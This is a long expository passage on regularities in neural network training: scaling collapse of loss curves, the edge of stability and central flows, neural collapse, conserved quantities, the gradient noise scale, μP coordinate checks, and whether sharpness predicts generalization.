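*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer can reach with a given amount of training compute. Using data from about 7,000 model checkpoints and six benchmarks, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that runs near the top of the range of scores at each level of compute. The curve shows what good current practice can achieve. It does not predict a particular model's score, and it can move as methods improve.

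### Whole loss curves with the same shape

A scaling law usually describes only the final loss of each run, so a ladder may provide just a few dozen data points, even though each run produces thousands of loss values. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the loss curves can have the same shape at every model size. They trained small transformers, with about 10 to 80 million parameters, to predict chess moves and image pixels. For each run, they subtracted the irreducible loss, divided the result by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for different sizes then lay almost exactly on top of each other, which physicists call a collapse.

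The law for L(N, D) explains why, at least when the learning rate is constant. A point partway through such a run is like the end of a shorter run. At the best split of compute, the data term is always α/β times the parameter term, however large the model is. When a fraction x of training is complete, the loss above E, divided by its final value, is therefore

ℓ(x) = (rx^(−β) + 1)/(r + 1), where r = α/β.

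The formula no longer depends on N. With both exponents equal to 0.36, a model of any size has 14 per cent more excess loss halfway through training than at the end. If the data grow faster or slower than the best split requires, N does not cancel, and the curves for different model sizes no longer coincide.

When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the loss no longer followed simple power laws, yet the curves matched even better. For up to the last half of training, the normalized curves of different models differed less than the unnormalized curves of a single model trained with different random seeds. This is possible because a run whose loss is high by chance late in training tends to have a slightly high final loss too, so dividing by the final loss cancels much of the shared noise. Qiu and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of the noise in stochastic gradient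 descent.

The match also depends on how the learning rate and the amount of data scale with model size. When Qiu and colleagues replaced μP with the same learning rate at every width, the curves separated even at small sizes, where the final losses were almost identical. The curves also separated when the data grew as N^1.2 instead of N^1.02. Qiu and colleagues interpret the collapse as evidence for a joint limit in which model size and training time grow together, which the usual infinite-width limit does not cover.

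Bergsma and colleagues repeated the test with language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters, changing width, depth, batch size and weight decay with scale. They found that the curves match when models of every size have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same fraction of the run over which the optimizer effectively averages its updates. This fraction is 1/(ηλT), where λ is the strength of the weight decay and T is the number of steps. The published curves for Meta's Llama 2 models do not match, because the models differed in tokens per parameter and in this averaging fraction.

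Collapse shows that the settings are consistent across sizes, but not that they are the best ones, since a family with equally poor settings at every size could also collapse. The best normalization is also unsettled. Qiu and colleagues got the best match by subtracting the irreducible loss, while Bergsma and colleagues did better by simply dividing by the final loss.

*Universal scaling law* used the shared shape to forecast the loss curve of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2. The fit used the whole loss curves of five smaller models, with an estimated 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters, and extrapolated about 130-fold in compute. The forecast came within 0.3 per cent of the large model's final loss and stayed within 0.7 per cent throughout. But the fit also used the first three of the large model's 95 checkpoints, from the first 23 per cent of training, so Microsoft could have made this forecast only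 after the run began.

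## Regularities in curvature, representations and weights

A loss curve shows how fast a network improves, but not which path its weights take. Researchers have found simple laws for a few other statistics of training. The best understood law concerns the curvature of the loss surface and, unlike most scaling laws, has a derivation that explains the measured number.

### The stability limit

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to every pair of parameters. Each eigenvector is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, S. Where S is high, the loss surface resembles a narrow valley with steep walls.

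Suppose that the loss along one direction is a parabola, hx²/2, where x is the distance from the lowest point. The gradient is hx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves x to

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x.

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηh. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, and it grows without bound once h exceeds 2/η, which is 100 for η = 0.02. At a curvature of 90 the factor is −0.8, so x jumps from one side of the valley to the other but gets closer to the bottom each time. At a curvature of 105 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is about 117 times as large. On a quadratic surface the error along each eigenvector changes independently in this way, so training is stable only if the curvature in the sharpest direction is below 2/η.

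In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness usually doesn't stay below 2/η during successful training. Theorists had usually assumed that it does, because each sufficiently small step is then certain to lower the loss. The experiments used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient from all the training examples at every step. One network had two hidden layers of width 200 and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 2/600, its sharpness rose through nearly all of training but stayed below the limit of 600.

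With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. On a parabola the swings would have kept growing, but in the network they subsided. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training, and the loss kept falling over long stretches despite many brief rises. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

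In another run they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300, so the learning rate had been holding it down. They saw the same pattern in eleven architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a transformer trained on text, and deep linear networks. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, changes the stability limit by a calculable factor. When they added it, the sharpness levelled off at the changed limit.

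Avoiding the edge of stability would make training very slow. When VGG, an image network, was trained with almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training at a learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at a rate of 0.16 took 329.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic approximation explains why the swings start but not why they stop, because it treats the curvature as constant. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) uses the next term of the Taylor expansion to explain why they stop. Weights at a distance x from the valley floor have an extra loss of Sx²/2, which is smaller where the valley is wider and its curvature S is lower. The gradient on the valley wall therefore contains an additional term, x²∇S/2, and gradient descent moves the weights towards a wider part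 of the valley.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the edge, one step changes x and y approximately as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2).

Here α is the rate at which following the gradient of the loss raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. When it passes the limit, y becomes positive, and x changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness falls, as the second equation shows. When it drops below the limit, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. Ecologists use equations of the same form to model predators and prey, where the oscillation corresponds to the predator and the sharpness to the prey.

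In an example from Damian and colleagues, a network trained with learning rate η = 0.02 reached a sharpness of 100 after about 2,200 steps and hovered there. They proved that, under conditions they checked on standard networks, the weights stay close to the path gradient descent would take if it could not enter regions sharper than 2/η. The proof assumes that training keeps pushing the sharpness up and that only one direction at a time exceeds the limit. In practice, several Hessian eigenvalues often reach the limit together, and the oscillations along their directions then interact, sometimes chaotically.

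### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by averaging over the oscillations. The average of x is zero, but the average of x², written σ², is not, so the term that lowers the sharpness remains. The averaged weights w follow

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S), where t counts steps.

Experiments show that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, and only σ² = 2α/β holds it there. Substituting this value gives the central flow, a smooth path with a penalty on curvature. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow equals gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When the curvature reaches 2/η in several directions, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it uniquely.

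The central flow predicts both the loss and the path. An oscillation with variance σ² in a direction of curvature 2/η adds σ²/η to the average loss. The loss along the central flow never rises, so the brief rises that engineers see come from the oscillation.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on six architectures, including transformers and convolutional networks, using small image datasets and an artificial sorting task. They ran each network and its central flow from the same starting weights. The two usually stayed close, while gradient flow drifted away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the swings in each unstable direction, even where the individual swings looked erratic. This is strong evidence because the central flow predicts the whole path of the weights without any constants fitted to the run.

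The prediction is less accurate at higher learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with non-smooth parts such as ReLU. It is also often less accurate with cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers and language models use, than with squared error. The derivation is not rigorous, and computing a central flow takes so much work that the tests used only small networks.

The same method worked for RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In a simplified version with one step size for all weights, the actual step size at the edge averages 2/S, the largest stable value. The chosen learning rate then sets the strength of the curvature penalty instead of the step size. A higher rate can slow training at first but steer it to flatter regions, where larger steps are possible. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from the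 flow, the loss fell more slowly in the long run.

The original theory did not cover momentum, so it did not apply to Adam, which is RMSProp with momentum. It also held the sharpness at exactly 2/η, whereas real sharpness overshoots that value and then settles. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the overshoot by adding an equation for the size of the swings. *Rod Flow* (2026) proposes another smooth model, which follows gradient descent precisely on a two-dimensional test surface where the central flow takes a different path. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) extends both kinds of flow to Adam. Both followed the optimizer on three architectures, but the central flow's error was 10 to 40 per cent larger than the rod flow's.

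### Training on small batches

In the small-batch training that developers actually use, the sharpness of the full loss settles below 2/η or does not settle at all. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does reach the limit. For each batch they took the gradient g and the Hessian H of that batch's own loss, and averaged over batches:

batch sharpness = average of gᵀHg / average of ‖g‖².

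In networks trained on two small image datasets, the typical curvature along a training step, measured on the loss of that step's own batch, rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and hovered there. This held for a range of batch sizes, learning rates and architectures. The full-batch sharpness was lower, especially with small batches. This accounts for an older observation that small batches lead training to flatter regions, but there is still no formula for how much lower the full-batch sharpness will be.

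Differences between batches also make the weights oscillate, even when the loss is a parabola with low curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano showed that a similar ratio, which uses the full-batch Hessian and divides by the squared length of the full-batch gradient, is close to 2/η whenever the weights oscillate, whatever the cause. A value of 2/η therefore does not prove that curvature is limiting training. They checked by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch during a run. This only enlarged the oscillations if batch sharpness had not yet reached the limit, but destabilized training and made the loss spike if it had.

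The evidence is more limited for language models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They measured sharpness after adjusting for each weight's step size, and calculated the matching stability limit. The adjusted sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the limit while the rate was constant, and rose again when it decayed.

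They also examined saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, using a measure of curvature that takes less computation. After an early drop, the curvature rose for the rest of training, which covered about 4 trillion tokens. The theory predicts this rise, because the learning rate was falling and the stability limit was therefore rising. The result shows that sharpening continues in a large model, but it doesn't show that the model stayed at the edge of stability.

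### Why sharpness rises

The account so far explains why the sharpness stops rising but not why it rises. One cause can be seen in a deep linear network with one neuron per layer. The weights multiply one another, so as they grow, a small change in any of them has a larger effect on the output. With two layers, weights p and q, and target s, the loss is (s − pq)²/2. If both weights start small and equal, the sharpness starts near s and ends at 2s. With L layers it ends at Ls^(2−2/L). For s = 4, the final sharpness is 8 with two layers and 32 with four.

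*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) uses a simple model to study what makes sharpness rise more during training. In real networks, sharpness rises more with more layers, more training examples or larger batches. Cohen and colleagues had found that it rises less in wider networks, which fits the theory of the lazy regime, where the Hessian of an infinitely wide network does not change.

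The loss function can also raise the sharpness. For a two-class problem, the second derivative of cross-entropy is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right class. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that in a very small network, training can move some examples towards p = 0.5 and so push the sharpness past 2/η. The same formula explains an exception Cohen and colleagues noticed, that with cross-entropy the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, when the network has become confident about its training examples.

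*Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) proves that sharpness rises through most of training in another simplified network. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that sharpness rises only when the level at which it would settle is above its starting value and the learning rate is small enough to allow the rise. No theory yet predicts how far the sharpness of a realistic network would rise. The edge of stability is therefore a law about where the rise stops, and it does not cover runs whose sharpness never reaches that point.

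### Neural collapse

A second regularity appears in the last hidden layer of a classifier. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues found that by the end of training, the representations of all the training examples in a class cluster tightly around their average. The class averages also become equally far from their common centre and from one another, so they form the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four.

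The angles follow from the symmetry. If C vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, c = −1/9, which is an angle of about 96 degrees. An experimenter can compare the measured angles with this value, which does not depend on the images or the architecture, and track the spread within each class as it shrinks towards zero.

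Simon and colleagues report that theorists have since derived this arrangement as the one that minimizes cross-entropy with a small amount of weight decay. The usual derivation assumes that training can put the last-layer representations anywhere. This assumption is reasonable for a large network that can fit every training example, but it leaves out the earlier layers and the content of the data. The derivation explains why the final arrangement is so regular, but not how the network reaches it or how well it will classify new images.

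The full pattern appears only when training continues until the network fits its examples almost perfectly. The regular simplex also requires classes of roughly equal size and at least C − 1 dimensions. A language model has far more possible tokens than dimensions, and the same passage of text can have several reasonable continuations, so its representations cannot collapse in this way.

A looser pattern extends to the earlier layers, where classes become better separated from one layer to the next, often at a steady rate. In large language models, each layer reduces one measure of next-token prediction error by roughly the same factor. A theoretical model reproduces some qualitative features of the progressive separation, but it is not derived from the equations of training.

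### The neural feature ansatz

The first layer of a trained network also has a regularity, which relates its weights W₁ to the way the output depends on the input. The matrix W₁ᵀW₁ shows how strongly the layer amplifies each direction in the input. Another matrix, the average gradient outer product, shows how strongly the network's output responds to each direction. To compute it, an experimenter takes the gradient of f with respect to the input x, multiplies it by its own transpose, and averages over the data. The neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed, is that the two matrices are proportional after training:

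W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ.

Suppose the network has learned a function g(u·x) that depends only on the direction u. Its gradient always points along u, so the matrix on the right has only one non-zero eigenvalue, with u as its eigenvector. The ansatz then predicts that the first layer responds only to u. The multi-index models describe this kind of feature learning too, but the ansatz applies to any data and doesn't require knowing the target.

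Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, though it often predicts quantities such as the top eigenvectors of W₁ᵀW₁ very accurately. Similar rules hold in deeper layers. Existing explanations of the rule are only partial. It must fail in the lazy regime, where W₁ᵀW₁ barely changes and so cannot reflect the task.

### Quantities that gradient flow conserves

The remaining regularity is exact under gradient flow, and its proof is short. Take a two-layer linear network W₂W₁x, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes the weights as

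dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG, dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ.

The product rule then gives

d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ − W₁GᵀW₂,

and d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt is exactly the same. The difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, for any dataset and any smooth loss. In the solution for deep linear networks, weights that start balanced stay balanced because this difference starts at zero.

The law comes from a symmetry. Multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged. In physics, Noether's theorem links every continuous symmetry to a conserved quantity, and a version of the same argument applies here. If a change in the weights leaves the loss the same, the gradient has no component in the direction of that change. Non-linear networks have symmetries too:

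| Change that leaves the output the same | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|
| Multiply the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number | Squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights |
| Rescale the weights just before a normalization layer | Their squared length |
| Add the same number to the scores of all classes before they become probabilities | The sum of the classes' biases |

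Simon and colleagues add a further case from attention layers, where rotating two of the weight matrices together changes nothing.

Real training takes finite steps, which break these laws by a calculable amount. For weights w before a normalization layer, the gradient g is perpendicular to w, so a step changes the squared length from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖². The weights can only grow unless something else shrinks them. In the linear network with one weight per layer, a step multiplies p² − q² by 1 − η²r², where r = s − pq is the remaining error. With η = 0.01 and r = 1, one step reduces p² − q² by 0.01 per cent.

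Large steps at the edge of stability have a much bigger effect. At a solution where pq = s, the sharpness is p² + q², which equals √((p² − q²)² + 4s²). Suppose s = 1 and the imbalance p² − q² starts at 3. Gradient flow keeps it at 3 and ends at a sharpness of about 3.6. With η = 0.8, the stability limit 2/η is 2.5, so gradient descent cannot settle there, and any stable solution has an imbalance of at most 1.5. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) cites a proof that large learning rates also lead to more balanced solutions in matrix factorization.

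Weight decay also breaks conservation, by shrinking the difference between the layers exponentially. Adam breaks it in a less regular way because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, which breaks the symmetry. The laws are most useful in practice as a baseline for calculating the effects of step size, noise and weight decay.

A two-layer linear network allows an exact check of the neural feature ansatz. Its average gradient outer product is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers are balanced, W₂ᵀW₂ equals W₁W₁ᵀ, and this product becomes (W₁ᵀW₁)². It then has the same eigenvectors as W₁ᵀW₁, as the ansatz predicts, but the eigenvalues are not proportional. For modes of strength 4 and 1, the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ are 4 and 1, while those of the average gradient outer product are 16 and 1. This may partly explain why the ansatz does well on top eigenvectors but is inexact.

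### Finding the right quantity

Sharpness multiplied by the learning rate comes to about 2 at the end of two runs, even when sharpness itself is 50 in one and 300 in the other. Without the learning rate, sharpness could easily be mistaken for one of the many statistics that follow no simple law. With small batches or Adam, the product is no longer about 2, and the regularity returns only after a correction for the batch or for each weight's step size.

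The freedom to choose a quantity also makes it easy to find false laws, because trying enough ratios will eventually turn up one that stays constant. Three of the regularities are more credible because their values don't depend on the details of the data: the edge of stability follows from a stability condition, the collapsed simplex from a minimum of the loss, and the conserved differences from a symmetry. The ansatz has no equally general derivation and is the least exact of the four. An experimenter can also test a law by changing a setting during training and checking whether the statistic moves to the predicted new value, as the sharpness did when Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate.

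## Cheap measurements for diagnosing a training run

An engineer can also use a quantity like sharpness to check a particular run. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be useful in this way, and above all to reduce the need for hyperparameter tuning. A useful diagnostic must take little computation compared with training and must predict something the engineer doesn't know yet, such as whether a larger batch would be wasteful or how well the model will do on new data. Its value should also show which setting to change.

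A measure should also stay the same when rescaling the weights doesn't affect the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it should not change a measure meant to predict test error.

### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

The gradient from a batch of B examples is the true gradient G plus noise, and the variance of the noise falls as 1/B. Small batches give mostly noise, while beyond some size extra examples barely improve the estimate. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, located the change between the two with the gradient noise scale:

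noise scale = tr(Σ)/|G|².

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, and its trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the gradient's components.

Suppose the loss surface has the same curvature h in every direction. A step with learning rate η along the batch gradient then changes the expected loss by

−η|G|² + ½η²h(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B).

With the best learning rate η, one step reduces the loss by |G|²/(2h) divided by 1 + (noise scale)/B. If the noise scale is 128, a batch of 128 gives half the greatest possible progress per step. A batch of 1,024 gives 89 per cent, so it uses eight times the computation for 1.8 times the progress. When the curvature differs between directions, the exact noise scale is tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG, where H is the Hessian. This is much harder to measure.

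Over a whole run, the theory predicts a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. Training at this batch size takes twice each minimum. The critical batch size should roughly equal the noise scale, averaged over the run.

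Two batch sizes are enough to estimate the noise scale, because noise makes a gradient longer. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Suppose it averages 5 for batches of 32 and 1.125 for batches of 1,024:

|G|² + tr(Σ)/32 = 5, |G|² + tr(Σ)/1,024 = 1.125.

Subtracting gives tr(Σ) = 3.875/(1/32 − 1/1,024) = 128. Then |G|² = 5 − 128/32 = 1, and the noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is 128. The measurement adds almost no computation when 32 processors share a batch of 1,024, because each processor already computes the gradient for its own 32 examples before the program averages the gradients. Single measurements are very noisy, so the software averages tr(Σ) and |G|² separately over many steps before dividing.

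McCandlish and colleagues compared the noise scale with the critical batch size in image classification, language modelling and games, and found that the two usually agreed to within an order of magnitude. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) to over 10 million observations for a system playing the game Dota 2, for which they had only a lower bound. For two image-generating models, however, the noise scale was well below the critical batch size. The noise scale is also too high when the learning rate is too low, so it is a useful estimate only if the run is reasonably well tuned.

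### Testing the rule on language models

The derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions, and neither holds for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They continued training each of several saved checkpoints of the open models OLMo 1B and 7B at several batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch size whose loss had caught up with that of the smaller ones after 2 billion tokens.

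The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for both models. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7B model it did not follow the same trend.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller errors in 433 runs covering image classifiers, language models of up to 1 billion parameters, and image generators. The noise scale broadly followed the critical batch size, but underestimated it for the language models and image generators and overestimated it for the classifiers.

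Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of too large a batch. Aach and colleagues called a batch too large once it needed 20 per cent more examples than perfect scaling would. According to the trade-off formula, this happens at about a fifth of the critical batch size as McCandlish and colleagues defined it, so the noise scale should look too high by a factor of about five. For the classifiers, most of the gap closed under the original definition. Merrill and colleagues asked only whether the loss eventually caught up, which allows much larger batches. But these differences can't explain why the noise scale was too low for language models in both studies.

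The choice of optimizer may explain some of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found much larger critical batch sizes with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent, and the formula for the noise scale doesn't include the optimizer. But Aach and colleagues used AdamW for all their models, so the optimizer alone doesn't explain the difference between tasks. They suspect uneven curvature, which is especially likely in language because some tokens are far more common than others. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) makes the related objection that a single number hides differences between directions, which can need different rules when their ratios of curvature to noise differ.

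Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, adapted the measure to the optimizer. For optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient component, they replaced the squared lengths with squared sums of absolute sizes:

noise scale = (Σσᵢ)²/(Σ|Gᵢ|)²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of component i across examples. They raised the batch size during training as this number grew. On a language model with 160 million parameters, training needed about two thirds fewer steps to reach the small-batch loss with three of the five optimizers. At 1 billion parameters the saving was 32 per cent with one optimizer and 12 per cent with another, and AdamW never reached the loss of the ordinary run. The method also multiplies the noise scale by a constant that the engineer has to tune.

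The noise scale may be more useful for comparing runs than for setting the batch size directly. Aach and colleagues found that, under μP, models of different widths had roughly the same noise scale once they reached the same loss, so measuring it on a small model can inform the batch size for a large one. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a guide to training large mixture-of-experts models, calls the simple noise scale a useful intuition rather than an exact estimator.

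Some developers estimate the critical batch size from a fitted law instead of measuring it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets it at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 100 billion training tokens, this gives about 3.4 million. The paper then subtracts 20 per cent as a safety margin and rounds down to a power of two, which gives 2.1 million. The law does not include model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) supports leaving it out, since its loss law implies that the effect of batch size on the number of steps depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on the number of parameters.

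### The coordinate check

μP prescribes a separate initial variance and learning rate for each kind of layer, and a programmer can easily get one wrong. The mistake may not be noticeable in a small model. The coordinate check finds it by training the same design at several widths for a few steps and plotting the typical size of one entry, or coordinate, of the activations against width. If the implementation is correct, the lines are flat.

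*Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), which introduces a new optimizer, gives a typical protocol. It uses five widths from 128 to 2,048, five random seeds and 20 steps per run, or 500 short steps in total. For each layer, it records the typical size of the outputs and how much the weight updates typically change them, neither of which should depend on width.

An upward slope means that the layer changes more as the network widens. If the programmer forgets to reduce a hidden layer's learning rate with width under Adam, for example, the measured change is eight times as large at width 2,048 as at width 256. A downward slope means that the layer learns less as the network widens, as in the lazy regime. Rescaling a layer by the same factor at every width would move its line up or down without changing the slope, so the check can't detect a learning rate that is wrong by a constant factor.

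*DIVER-1* (2025), which presents a model of electrical recordings from inside the skull, ran the check at four widths before scaling up. The activations grew with width under the standard parameterization and stayed level under μP. In full training runs, the loss of the widest model rose above 100 without μP, while with μP the loss stayed low at every width.

The check can also expose a mistake in the theory. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) studies an architecture that keeps a running memory of the text. The rescaled internal vectors did not stay constant across widths under the original μP rule, but they did under a rule derived for this architecture.

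Very narrow networks can fail the check even when the code is correct, because μP is derived for infinite width. In *Extending μP* (2026), the best learning rate settled only beyond a width of 128 or 256, depending on the optimizer. A network can also pass and still transfer its settings badly, because the check covers only the first few steps, and Kosson and colleagues found that the alignment μP assumes disappears soon after training starts. Passing shows only that the programmer has implemented the rule correctly.

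### Estimating sharpness

The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Its largest eigenvalue can still be found, because multiplying the Hessian by a vector v requires only gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ))/ε, for small ε.

Software can compute the same product exactly by differentiating ∇L · v. To find the sharpness, an experimenter starts with a random v and repeatedly replaces it with Hv, rescaled to length 1. Each round increases v's component along the sharpest direction relative to its other components. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 90, the ratio of the first component to the second grows by a factor of only 1.11 per round, so increasing it a hundredfold takes about 44 rounds.

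Kalra and colleagues report that iterative methods for measuring sharpness can need hundreds of rounds and sometimes fail to converge. The fast attention code in modern language models often can't compute second derivatives. Most studies of sharpness have therefore used networks of around 10 million parameters.

They applied a measure that takes less compute, critical sharpness, to OLMo-2. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimizer's next update would raise the loss. To find η_c, they double or halve a first guess until they have one value below it and one above, then narrow the interval. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no further gradients.

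On a quadratic surface under gradient descent, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared gradient in each eigenvector's direction. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and a tenth of the squared gradient lies in the sharper direction, critical sharpness is 10.9, far below the true sharpness of 100. In small full-batch experiments, critical sharpness stayed nearly constant early in training and then jumped to the stability limit, while the true sharpness rose steadily. An engineer can use critical sharpness to find how large a step is safe now, but may get little warning from it that training is approaching the limit.

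Kalra and colleagues also used the measure to choose data. When developers train a finished language model further on mathematics, it tends to lose other abilities, so they mix in some of the original training data. Kalra and colleagues computed updates from different mixtures for OLMo-2 7B and measured how large a step each allowed before the loss rose on any of several tasks. A mixture with about 70 per cent original data allowed the largest step. When they then trained the model on each mixture for 1 billion tokens, about 60 per cent original data gave the best compromise between school mathematics problems and a test of general knowledge. This result comes from one model and one pair of abilities, but the measure gave a rough prediction of the best mixture before training, which engineers can use to adjust the share of original data.

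### Whether flat solutions generalize better

Researchers have long suspected that networks in flat regions of the loss surface do better on new data, since a small shift in the surface would hardly change their loss. In 2017 Dinh and colleagues objected that a network's sharpness can change while the function it computes stays the same. For example, suppose two weights p and q affect the output only through their product, with loss (1 − pq)²/2. The settings p = q = 1 and p = 10, q = 0.1 give the same function and the same test error, but the sharpness, p² + q², is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second.

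Sharpness can still predict stability, since gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 is stable at the first setting and unstable at the second. The objection applies only to using sharpness to predict test error.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) argued that sharpness must be combined with the size of the weights. Later researchers built weight size into the measure, for example by multiplying each second derivative by the sizes of the two weights involved. With this scaling, the largest eigenvalue in the example is 2(pq)², which is 2 for both settings.

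A measure corrected for scale may still predict nothing. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reported the first very large test. It trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on two image datasets, varying seven hyperparameters, and computed more than 40 measures for each network. It then tested how closely each measure's ranking of the networks matched their ranking by the gap between training and test performance. Kendall's coefficient scores this agreement from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.4 means the measure orders 70 per cent of pairs of networks correctly.

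A measure could score well just by reflecting one influential hyperparameter, so the study also computed the coefficient while varying one hyperparameter at a time, then averaged the results. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) uses the same method to come closer to a causal relationship. Many measures based on the size of the weights had negative scores, meaning they ranked networks in the wrong order more often than not. Measures based on sharpness did relatively well, as did some based on the course of optimization.

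Dziugaite and colleagues objected in 2020 that averages can hide failures. If a measure explains generalization, it should work whichever hyperparameter the experimenter changes. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting and judged each measure by its worst result across many experimental conditions. No measure did better than chance by this standard.

Sharpness also did poorly in tests on more modern networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) compared several scale-corrected definitions of sharpness, including on transformers trained to classify photographs. Sharpness had a clear positive correlation with test error in some narrow settings, such as one type of network on CIFAR-10 with particular data augmentation, but the correlation disappeared when all the models were compared together. Using the gap between training and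 test error instead of test error made little difference. The study advised researchers to avoid blanket statements such as "flat minima generalize better".

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports stronger correlations for a new measure based on how the Hessian's eigenvalues are distributed. But the measure has an adjustable constant, and the comparison uses whichever value gives the highest correlation. This inflates the correlation, and an engineer with a new network would not know which value to use. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tests sixteen pairs of measures, each combining one measure of sharpness with one of complexity. It finds that sharpness measured with small but finite changes to the weights can explain generalization substantially better or worse than sharpness computed from derivatives.

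### Heavy tails in the weights

Measuring sharpness requires data, which outsiders often lack for commercial models. Martin and Mahoney proposed a measure that uses only the weights. For each weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW and plot how often each size occurs. In a large matrix of independent random numbers, the eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Trained networks often have a long tail of large eigenvalues, where the frequency of an eigenvalue λ falls roughly as λ^(−α). With α = 2, eigenvalues ten times as large are a hundred times rarer, and with α = 4 they are ten thousand times rarer.

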